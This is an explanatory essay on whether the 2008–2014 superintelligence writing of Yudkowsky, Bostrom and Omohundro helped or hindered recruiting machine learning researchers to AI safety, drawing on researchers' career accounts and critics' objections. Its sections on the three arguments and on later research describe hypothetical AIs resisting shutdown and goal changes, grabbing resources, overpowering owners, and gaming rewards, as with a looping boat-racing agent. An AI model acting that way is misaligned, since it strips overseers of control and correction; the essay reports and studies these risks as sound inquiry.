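# Did the superintelligence writing of 2008–2014 help or hinder the recruitment of machine learning researchers to AI safety?

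## The writing, its readers and what is in dispute

Between about 2008 and 2014, a small group of writers published blog posts, forum essays, academic papers and popular books arguing that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Most of them worked outside machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data, and the effect of their work on ML researchers is still disputed. One doctoral student credited the blog essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of this early material, with nearly every change in the months when the student turned a PhD towards AI safety. But Kaufman (2017), in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, reported that an ML researcher described a web page Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 as clearly the work of a crank.

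AI safety is research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm on the scale of human extinction. Its advocates want to recruit ML researchers, both students and established scientists, because the field needs people who understand how the systems work. A professor who comes to think the risk is real but continues the same research as before is sympathetic to AI safety but has not been recruited to it.

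### The texts and their intended readers

The central ideas predate 2008. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace them to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, and to the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay on a coming "singularity" mentioned human extinction as one possible outcome. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who worried about global catastrophe, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" in *Our Final Century* and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. People writing about superintelligence in 2008 inherited that reputation along with the ideas.

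In 2000 Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on a group blog, Overcoming Bias. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the blog's general theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky's daily posts there, the Sequences, ran until 2009 and became the first content of LessWrong, a community forum that opened in February of that year, or in early March according to the EA Forum.

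The Sequences were for anyone who wanted to reason better and required no knowledge of ML, but concern about AI safety motivated the project. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on the AI problem than hoped, so he began teaching the reasoning skills that such research would need while still looking for researchers to train. The forum drew more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak, between 2011 and 2013.

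Yudkowsky wrote for a different public in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that also covered asteroid strikes and physics disasters. It opens by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) added that there were no major works on the subject to cite. The chapter also discusses neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Yudkowsky thought that the early researchers who expected intelligence from them had been closer to alchemists than to civil engineers. He also argued that the most powerful techniques of the day were incompatible in basic ways with "Friendly AI", a superintelligent AI designed from the start to be good for people. An ML student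 who read the chapter a few years later would have found early hopes for the field's leading method treated as wishful thinking.

Omohundro (2008) wrote *The basic AI drives* for people trying to build intelligent machines. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, and Omohundro summarised it in a ten-minute talk to AGI researchers in Memphis in March 2008. He argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system, whatever its goal or internal design, would come to protect itself, guard its goal and gather resources. Omohundro, whose degree was in physics, was an exception among the authors because he also had a reputation as a pioneer of machine learning.

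Philosophers then took up the subject. In 2010, David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, recasting Good's idea as a formal argument whose premises other philosophers could attack one at a time. Chalmers concluded that human-level AI would lead to far greater intelligence unless something, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision, prevented it. Nick Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, wrote for a similar readership. His paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) set out two theses about the goals of intelligent machines, and later authors used its definitions.

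The popular books came last. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013 and told general readers that the race towards human-level AI would probably end badly for them. The title echoes Good's line, quoted by Burden and colleagues, that an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Bostrom uses the word to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He mainly argues that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be very fast, and could leave a system whose aims conflict with human interests in control of the future. The book became a *New York Times* best-seller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it.

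None of these texts appeared at an ML conference or in an ML journal. ML researchers who came across them did so as members of the general public, as readers of philosophy, or through the AGI community, whose own standing was doubtful.

### Three arguments

The case for danger in these works rests on three ideas, and the later quarrel over presentation makes little sense without them.

The first is the intelligence explosion. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will also surpass them at designing machines. A program that could do the job of the engineers who built it would write a successor slightly better at that job. The successor would do the same, and after enough rounds the programs would be far beyond the engineers. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic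 Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute's purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from this process.

Good's reasoning leaves open how fast AI would improve itself. Progress would accelerate if each improvement made the next one easier to find, and become very slow if each made the next one harder. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI's ability to improve itself online in late 2008, and the collected exchange, with later additions, fills more than 700 pages. The charity evaluator GiveWell gave a historical reason to doubt rapid progress in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), noting that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

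Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. He gives the example of an AI whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which a system can apply to counting sand as well as to curing disease. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and be moved by it. Bostrom answered that even if this were true of a fully rational being, the thesis would still hold, because a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps moral facts or responds to them.

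By itself, the thesis implies only that dangerous combinations are possible. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that it does not establish how easy it would be to give an AI a particular goal. The worry also depends on his further claim that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values.

The wording of the orthogonality thesis affected the response to it. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's one-sentence statement of the thesis too "jargony" to accept or reject. He guessed that it all meant roughly the same thing.

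Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals will have the same intermediate aims. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of the Memphis talk, uses the example of a chess robot. If the robot chooses whatever actions lead to the most wins, and can foresee that it would win no more games once switched off, it will act to keep itself running. It will also try to get more computing power, because that helps it win, and resist changes to its goal, because they would mean fewer wins in future. Survival, resources and an unaltered goal are useful for almost any purpose, so nobody has to program a system to seek them.

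Omohundro told the audience that such a machine would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom accepted the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He noted that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but no one would call that a drive. The two descriptions share most of their logic, but a sceptical scientist might well have reacted differently to each.

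Together, the three ideas yield the scenario that made the early writing famous. A factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible becomes far more capable than its owners, stops them from interfering, and converts the Earth into paperclips. The AI bears no malice, and GiveWell's reviewers stress that it causes harm by pursuing a flawed goal exactly as written, not by misunderstanding its instructions. They also pointed out the assumption that advanced AI will be an agent, a system that models the world, scores possible actions and carries out the best one. Many technical readers would have questioned this assumption. An image classifier of 2012 only labeled pictures, and GiveWell thought it plausible that powerful tools of this kind would arrive well before powerful agents.

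### Machine learning and AI safety at the time

The writing appeared while ML was changing. Neural networks were decades old, but faster hardware finally allowed researchers to build large, deep ones in 2012. Burden and colleagues recount that the networks' popularity exploded from then on, with high performance at image recognition and then human-level play in most Atari video games. Someone who formed an opinion of superintelligence in 2009 was judging it against much weaker systems than someone who read Bostrom's book in 2014.

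Talking about human-level AI was professionally risky. The field had a history of large promises followed by public failure, and Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 chapter that this had created a taboo on discussing human-level capabilities, and a stronger one against anybody who seemed to claim abilities they had not demonstrated in running code. Careful researchers avoided the word AGI, and Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has recalled that the subject was still marginal in 2014. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig were among the exceptions. They gave three pages of their widely used AI textbook to the possibility that success in AI could end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky there.

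Very few people earned a living from AI safety. In October 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI*, counted fourteen MIRI employees and associates with "research" in their titles, a couple of whom worked on social and historical questions. He put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million. GiveWell gave the same figure in August 2015 for MIRI and for FHI, where AI was one subject among several. Alexander compared MIRI's budget with the $400 million that Google had paid for the company of Shane Legg, an AI researcher whose early work had received a MIRI grant.

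Researchers convinced by the arguments had few places to go and not much of a research programme to join. Until 2013 MIRI divided its effort between research, training in rationality and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. That April it announced that it would shift from public outreach to the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI reported in its strategic plan for 2014, which Alexander quotes, that AI researchers had begun to accept that the problem was important and to ask what they and their students could do about it. MIRI was still writing the technical agenda that would have answered them. A shortage of defined work may therefore explain why some sympathetic researchers were not recruited in these years, whatever they thought of the writing.

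GiveWell found that the mainstream computer science community had given the risk limited attention before an open letter in early 2015 that many prominent ML researchers signed. Around the same time, Musk gave $10 million for research grants, about ten times MIRI's annual spending. *Superintelligence* had come out only months before these events, but its influence on them is hard to separate from that of advances in ML.

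### Three questions and four answers

Alexander's post records an argument with an anonymous critic who had a physics doctorate and worked in ML. Alexander credited MIRI with winning the attention of Stephen Hawking, Musk and Russell, and with helping to turn the intelligence explosion from a crackpot notion into one that public intellectuals took seriously. The critic answered, "Popular books aren't the way to get researchers to notice you," and thought MIRI should be judged by citations from working AI researchers, of which it had hardly any. Neither measure counts recruits, because Hawking's endorsement may not have moved any ML researchers, and a student could read the Sequences, change career and never cite MIRI.

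Much of the later debate conflates separate questions, including whether the early writing drew any ML researchers into AI safety and whether it put any off. A few credible first-person accounts can establish that it drew some in, though not how common this was. Whether it put any off is harder to investigate. People who dismissed the subject seldom write about having done so and do not appear in surveys of the AI safety community, so judging the writing only by those who stayed introduces survivorship bias.

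The remaining question is whether the writing did better, on balance, than a plainer presentation of the same concerns would have done. Suppose that ten researchers joined because of the Sequences and thirty others decided the subject was nonsense. To estimate the writing's counterfactual effect, one would also need to know how many of the ten would have joined anyway, perhaps a few years later when the systems had become impressive, and how many of the thirty would have listened to a soberer author. Alexander acknowledged this difficulty in 2014, allowing that MIRI's supporters might have pressed Google for an AI ethics board in exactly the same way even if they had never heard of MIRI.

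There are four main positions on these questions, and some are compatible, since the same book can win over one reader and repel another. The most favourable is that the early writing brought capable ML researchers to a problem that almost nobody else was describing. The second is that its style and associations made the subject look unserious to the scientists whose help was most needed. The third is that it recruited people to build AGI rather than to make it safe, by persuading ambitious readers that AGI was possible and momentous. The fourth is that it made little difference, because many ML researchers never came across it (some of those Kaufman spoke to in 2017 did not know that any effort to reduce the risk existed) and the progress of AI would have brought the others to the subject anyway.

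## The case that it drew researchers in

The case that the early writing helped recruitment rests on how little else there was to read about AI risk. Around 2010 a student could finish a good ML degree without hearing a teacher argue that advanced AI might destroy humanity. If almost nobody in the field was making that argument, the first ML researchers to act on it must have met it elsewhere, in blogs, forums, philosophy papers and popular books. Even a few recruits could have made a difference. The first people to enter a field start its teams, choose its problems and train later arrivals, so ten recruits in 2012 could have mattered more than a hundred in 2022.

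Some people who entered AI safety early became influential. Paul Christiano, interviewed in Filan (2021), finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to pursue what people intend. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also describes him as a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and as a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Rohin Shah leads the work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind. If the early writing brought in even a few people like these, it had a large effect, but their careers alone are not evidence of what brought them in.

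### From Yudkowsky and Omohundro to a textbook

Russell and Norvig were the main exception to the field's silence, and even they relied on the early writing. The third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009), repeated Omohundro's warning about a chess program. It also repeated the advice in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter that designers should build friendliness into a machine from the start, while allowing for flaws in their design and for changes in the machine as it learns. Russell and Norvig then restated this advice as a problem that a computer scientist would recognise. The designer has to set up checks and balances for a system that changes over time, and give it a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by desirability) that stays friendly through those changes.

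Students who read the argument in this book were therefore getting Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's ideas second-hand. Probably not many students read it, because the passage comes near the end of a book of more than a thousand pages, in a philosophy chapter that an algorithms course could easily skip.

In November 2014 Russell defended the same line of argument in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short reply to sceptics on the website Edge. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as moonshine in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell accepted that many arguments for worrying about AI were poor, especially those that merely extrapolated the growth of computing power or expected machines to become conscious and evil. He complained that the sceptics were answering these and ignoring the better arguments, which he attributed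 to Omohundro and Bostrom.

Russell's own version starts with the utility function that people write to guide an AI system's actions, and it does not require the machine to be conscious. Because human values are hard to pin down, people may leave out something they care about. If a system maximises a score that depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, software that plans a factory's production by output and cost alone might pick a plan that poisons the local river, because pollution does not lower the plan's score. Russell also accepted Omohundro's point about self-protection and resources. He concluded that AI researchers should aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, rather than for intelligence as such.

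Russell, a senior AI scientist, improved the early writing's standing by naming Bostrom and Omohundro as the people with the serious arguments. This is weaker evidence of recruitment, because his interest predated their work. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, included a section near its end on what would happen if AI succeeded. Bostrom and Omohundro may have given him sharper statements of a worry he already had.

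Russell's research group at Berkeley then worked on the problem. Alexander, reviewing Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, noted that Bostrom had ended by calling for people to start working on how to control superintelligent machines, and that Russell was now reporting progress. In the paperclip story, the machine takes an order as its final goal. Russell proposed that a robot should instead treat the order as evidence about what its owner wants. A robot that is unsure whether "make paperclips" means using one metal rod or the whole planet will ask, because a wrong guess could work against the owner's real wishes. If the owner lunges for the off switch, the robot learns that its present course is probably a mistake, so it has a reason to let the owner switch it off.

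The proposal has gaps, as Slate Star Codex explained with another paperclip example. Suppose a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered that values might depend on the day could not learn this from any amount of evidence. But if it considered every possibility, it would never learn anything general, since each observation might apply only to that person in that room at that minute.

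In Russell's case, the path from the early writing to academic research is fairly easy to follow. He closed his chapter on the debate over AI risk with a passage from Alexander's blog. By 2019 he was also answering other AI researchers. The ML researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

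### Students who changed direction

Shah was one of the students who joined Russell's centre at Berkeley. He had begun a PhD in program synthesis, which is getting computers to write programs. According to the editors of his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he made the move at the start of his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, dates Shah's involvement to 2017 and counts him among the first few per cent of people to work on the problem professionally.

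In an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah recalled first worrying that people would find it very difficult to oversee systems whose arguments they struggled to follow, and that a very intelligent system might reason in an alien way that people could not monitor. Both worries are close to Bostrom's, but Shah did not name a book or a blog, and by 2017 he could have come across them in research papers or in conversation.

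Jan Leike's account fits the favourable view better because it begins around 2012. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike recalled becoming interested in AGI and its safety at about that time, when he was a master's student working on software verification (proving that programs behave as they should) and wondering what to do with his career. He said he got into the field by "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". There was little online about AGI safety in 2012 apart from the early writing, so he had very probably read some of it.

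Yet the only work Leike named was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable way the world might work, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and searches all possible sequences of actions for the best. Nobody could ever run it, but Leike could prove theorems about it, which appealed to him when it was unclear how anyone would build AGI. He did his PhD with Hutter, and one of its results came from a collaboration with MIRI. AIXI may have been as important as any warning in drawing a student with his background to AI safety.

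Leike then joined DeepMind, where he kept the central scenario of the early writing but eventually changed his methods. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he called a powerful AI with a badly specified goal the classical scenario, and said that one focus of his research was giving a machine a good objective.

Leike, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They used human feedback because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to score with a written rule. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the person's choices and used them to score the robot's behaviour, and the robot learned by trial and error to raise its score. If the person stopped giving feedback while the robot was still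 learning, the robot could move on to behaviour that the network had never seen, which the network would keep scoring, confidently but wrongly. This gave researchers a small, harmless example of the classical scenario to study.

Victoria Krakovna was already a doctoral student, working between statistics and ML, when she took up AI safety. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Victoria Krakovna*, she recalled that she got involved in the rationality community (which had grown up around LessWrong) during graduate school and became convinced that AI safety and the long-term future were important. She then co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, shifted her thesis towards ML, and joined DeepMind's safety team after her PhD.

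The institute organised the open letter of early 2015 and distributed Musk's research grants. Through Krakovna, a forum that began with Yudkowsky's blog posts therefore helped persuade prominent ML researchers to endorse safety research publicly. It is hard to say how much it helped, because she was one of the institute's several founders and credited a community without naming anything she had read.

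The most direct testimony to a text's influence comes from the doctoral student who credited Yudkowsky's blog essays. Such accounts deserve some skepticism, because years later people remember one striking book more easily than months of conversation, and they may have opened the book only because their friends already took the subject seriously. Reading is also less decisive for some people than it is in conversion stories. The mathematics graduate who wrote *How I failed to form views on AI safety* read both *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, took a course on AGI safety, and still had no good model of why other people thought the subject important. The graduate decided to remedy this by having more personal conversations with them.

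Students are the largest group in these accounts, although only Leike was still choosing a career when he started reading. None of them said what they would have done otherwise, but their earlier subjects give some idea. Leike was in software verification, Shah in program synthesis and Krakovna nearer to statistics. Leike and Shah came to ML because of their concern about AI, rather than leaving a career in mainstream ML for AI safety, and Krakovna moved further into ML for related reasons. The early writing may therefore have helped bring capable people to AI safety while having much less success with scientists already in ML.

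### Established scientists and the people around them

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knew the early writing for years without acting on it. In *Book Review*, a blog post from October 2019, he recalled knowing Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006. He had never ranked paperclip-making AI among humanity's more urgent threats and saw it as a distraction from climate change. He was also repelled by what he saw as the "cultier aspects" of the rationality community, and once toyed with renaming his blog "More Wrong".

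Four things later brought Aaronson closer. Progress in deep learning led him to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in his lifetime. When bloggers attacked a comment he had written in 2014 about his youth, he learned who his friends were, and Alexander wrote a long defence of him. He also came to admire Alexander's blog as a whole. Finally, people concerned with AI risk began to publish research papers with problems he could imagine working on, around the time his former student Christiano "defected" (Aaronson's word) from quantum computing to AI risk.

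None of the four reasons was an argument from the Sequences or *Superintelligence*. One reader commented that two of them concerned hurt feelings and good blogging, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The early writing still deserves some indirect credit, since Alexander had been a well-known contributor to LessWrong before starting Slate Star Codex. In 2019 Aaronson was sympathetic but did not know whether the risk was worth worrying about. In 2022, about sixteen years after he first knew Yudkowsky, he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

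Conversation may have been important for other senior scientists too. In an online comment, Krakovna gave a "David" much of the credit for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, taking AI risk seriously, because the two had talked about alignment many times during David's PhD. This is presumably David Krueger, who now researches the alignment of deep learning systems and did his PhD at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded (Trazzi, 2023, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*). The example counts in favour of the early writing only if that writing had helped convince Krueger.

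The evidence includes few established scientists, and none of them described changing direction because of an early text they had read. Russell comes closest, but he was already worried. The writing seems to have reached senior people mainly through younger ones. That influence is real but hard to measure, because a supervisor who has argued with a student for years will remember only the student, whose views may have started from a blog post, a lecture or the student's own reflection.

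### The filtering argument

One defence of the early writing is that its length and oddity were an advantage. The Sequences ran to hundreds of posts, required patience with unfamiliar ideas and came from an author outside the universities. Readers who finished them and took the conclusion seriously, when nearly everyone in ML dismissed it, had shown that they were willing to follow an argument their colleagues rejected. AI safety needed such people around 2012, because the field had few jobs and no agreed methods, and joining it carried some career risk. A short, respectable article might have reached more readers, but it would not have shown which of them were willing to go against their colleagues.

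Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 ML students start reading the texts and that 20 of them are independent-minded in this sense. The texts put off half of those 20 and 95 per cent of the other 980. That leaves 10 independent-minded readers and 49 others, so the independent-minded share rises from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. The higher share would help a small group whose members need to find one another, but the number of independent-minded readers has halved. Because the filter adds no suitable recruits, it is worth having only if the benefit of gathering some of them in one place outweighs the harm of losing the rest.

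Aaronson resembles one of the lost ten. In a review of Tom Chivers's book on the rationality community, he praised Chivers, a journalist, for working to understand complicated arguments before attacking them. He also liked that rationalists enjoy having their views challenged. He had the temperament that the filter was supposed to select for, but the community's manner still kept him away for years. If his case is typical, the texts selected partly for tolerance of a particular style, which has no obvious connection to research ability.

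Getting through the filter also took time. Aaronson remarked that a newcomer could learn the same ideas much faster from Chivers's book than by spending years on the blogs. That difference might determine whether a doctoral student with experiments to run engaged with the ideas at all.

There is some evidence on the other side. Several recruits disagreed with the texts, as one would expect if the texts had attracted people who think for themselves.

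### What the converts rejected

Perry (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, asked Shah how his views had changed since he entered the field. "I was just so wrong initially," Shah replied. He had arrived with the idea of working out people's utility function and having an AI maximise it. The technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from what they do.

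Shah came to see serious obstacles. If a program assumes that people always act in their own best interests, a graduate student who plans badly and misses a deadline will seem to enjoy missing deadlines. If the program allows for mistakes, someone who takes an apple over an orange may like apples, or may like oranges and be extremely bad at getting them. Other researchers had already proved that behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two without further assumptions about how people plan. Shah also expected people's values to change as the world changed, so an AI that maximised today's values for ever would go wrong in ways nobody could predict.

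He therefore gave up the paperclip story's picture of an AI that pursues a single goal over the long term. He preferred systems that help people with what they want now and stay under their control. He had also read the arguments for gradual progress by Christiano and the research group AI Impacts, and came to expect continuous improvement instead of a sudden leap. On that view, smaller failures should come before any catastrophe. His example was a boat-racing program that OpenAI had trained to score points. As Leike describes it, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting buoys that kept reappearing, and never finished the race.

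Some of these points were missing from what newcomers read. Shah told Perry that the safety literature popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, did not really discuss them. This difference affected his estimate of the danger. AI Impacts' *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports that Shah, then a doctoral student, saw a 90 per cent chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention.

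In his conversation with Wiblin, Shah accepted Yudkowsky's argument as a reason to think that misaligned goals are plausible, but could not see how Yudkowsky got from there to "extremely likely". He found no other argument that made catastrophe the default outcome. He said he works on AI safety because a plausible catastrophe is enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. A text can therefore help to recruit a reader who rejects its conclusion, as long as the reader comes away thinking that the danger is possible and that more people should work on it.

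Leike also distanced himself from the alarm of the early writing. In 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that most people who cared about the far future were "very alarmist", and that polarised debate did not help. His doctoral research was in the abstract, mathematical style that MIRI favoured, but deep learning's success at Atari games and Go convinced him that researchers should experiment on real systems. By 2019 he thought that people who want AGI to be safe should be part of the project that builds it and understand the technology in detail.

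The same pattern appears on a larger scale in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The reviewer, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years and agrees with about half of the book, writes that many of his converts now study how AI systems work, design ways to monitor them or audit the companies that make them, while others went on to build AI. This is good evidence from an insider that the early writing recruited people, though the reviewer does not say how many of them were ML researchers. The review also suggests that the recruits' later work has little in common with what Yudkowsky wanted. He thinks most of the people working on such safety measures are attempting the impossible, and many of them regard his views as absurd and extreme.

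## The case that it put researchers off

Shah, Leike and the other recruits could reject parts of the early writing because they had read it. Researchers who gave up on the subject after a page or two left less evidence. The most visible signs of trouble between the writers and the profession are the public objections that several prominent AI scientists made between 2009 and 2016. But some of these scientists may have been responding to films or newspaper headlines rather than to the blogs or books, so it matters what each of them was objecting to.

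### The 2009 panel and Rodney Brooks

The earliest of these statements came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, the 25 participants included Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became well-known critics of worry about superintelligence. They met in late February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Some presented highlights that July at IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference.

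In August, the co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, and wanted to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. They named Kurzweil as an example of radical utopian views, and popular novels and films as examples of catastrophic ones. Panel members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro appears in the report.

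The panel's members nevertheless agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood. One member, the ML theorist David McAllester, went further in a blog post quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He wrote that most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in AI, but he thought it prudent to consider "friendly AI" because the future was so uncertain, using Yudkowsky's term with approval.

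About five years later Bart Selman, the other co-chair, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panel members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This is good evidence that the source and tone of the warnings counted against them with senior scientists. But Selman also reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Tone was probably not the chief obstacle, since better image recognition would not have removed an objection to tone.

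Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum, was much blunter. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 11 November 2014), he called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and a waste of time. He was responding to a spate of newspaper articles and to some "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". He argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and that both were probably centuries away. Even the Roomba, perhaps the most independent robot then on sale, treated a person as just another obstacle.

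Brooks described MIRI as an organisation with researchers "worrying about evil AI", yet he cited one of its quantitative reports to support his own case. In it, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts did no better than anyone else and that forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks called the report "more sober" and took it to show that everybody was guessing.

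LessWrong readers discussing the essay in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* complained that Brooks had argued against the wrong kind of AI. They agreed that an AI that hates people is unlikely, but objected that the paperclip maker does not hate anyone. One of them conceded that some of his arguments also applied to an indifferent machine. The paperclip maker still has to outwit its owners, and Brooks thought any machine able to do so was a very long way off.

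### Ng's remark about Mars

In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a journalist asked Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, about the warnings of Musk and Hawking. Ng replied that people building AI products saw no realistic way for their software "to turn evil", and that few of the people he talked to thought the field was on a path to sentience. Overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Russell later answered this comparison with one about an asteroid. Ng was more worried about the effect of AI on jobs.

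The word "evil" suggests that Ng was responding to the headlines. Musk had been telling audiences that by developing AI "we are summoning the demon" (quoted later in Inverse). Yudkowsky and Bostrom had always said that the danger did not depend on malice, and only months earlier Russell had complained about sceptics who responded to talk of demons and ignored the actual argument. Someone who knew the paperclip story from Bostrom's book would not have rebutted it by saying that software cannot turn evil.

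His point about time does not directly answer the books either. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. A danger several centuries away could still deserve attention if preparing for it took long enough. Ng's comparison also requires that nobody can do anything useful yet.

Ng disagreed with the books as well as the headlines when he told the journalist that the danger was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. Bostrom had ended his book by calling for people to start. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI), a reader similarly thought that Ng was against "Hollywood" and the idea that the danger was close, and that his real objection was the lack of a fruitful open problem. This was a fair complaint in early 2015, since MIRI had only just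 set out a technical agenda and most of the problems in it were far from anything an ML researcher knew how to do.

The books influenced the headlines, however. Musk had praised *Superintelligence*, and his warnings spread its conclusion to a far larger public without its reasoning, so Ng may have been reacting to Bostrom indirectly. Whether this counts against the early writing depends on how responsible an author is for what famous readers say, and on whether Musk and Hawking would have spoken up without the book. Their fame made the warnings hard to ignore, but neither man could explain them to Ng as a fellow machine learning researcher.

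Ng repeated the comparison in 2016 with small changes. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported from a data conference in San Francisco on 9 March that he now spoke of "killer robots". He did not object to other people forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one, although he had been a member of the 2009 panel. In a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he dismissed worry about "AI evil superintelligence", still using the word "evil" but now also the title word of Bostrom's book. He complained that policymakers were already spending resources on a phantom.

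Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, was milder at the time. A reader in the same LessWrong discussion summarised a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, but agreed with Musk that it would raise important issues when it was. LeCun thought that people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet, partly because the public overestimated it. He too was responding to Musk, and the summary contains no complaint about Yudkowsky, Bostrom or how they wrote.

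### Etzioni's survey and the Stanford report

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was the only one of these critics to criticize Bostrom's book directly. He had first objected to the popular version of the argument. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted Etzioni, who was. Etzioni argued that the "popular dystopian vision" confuses intelligence with autonomy. A program may be extremely good at solving problems without acting on its own initiative. This resembles GiveWell's point about tools and agents, and it is relevant to the serious argument as well as the films.

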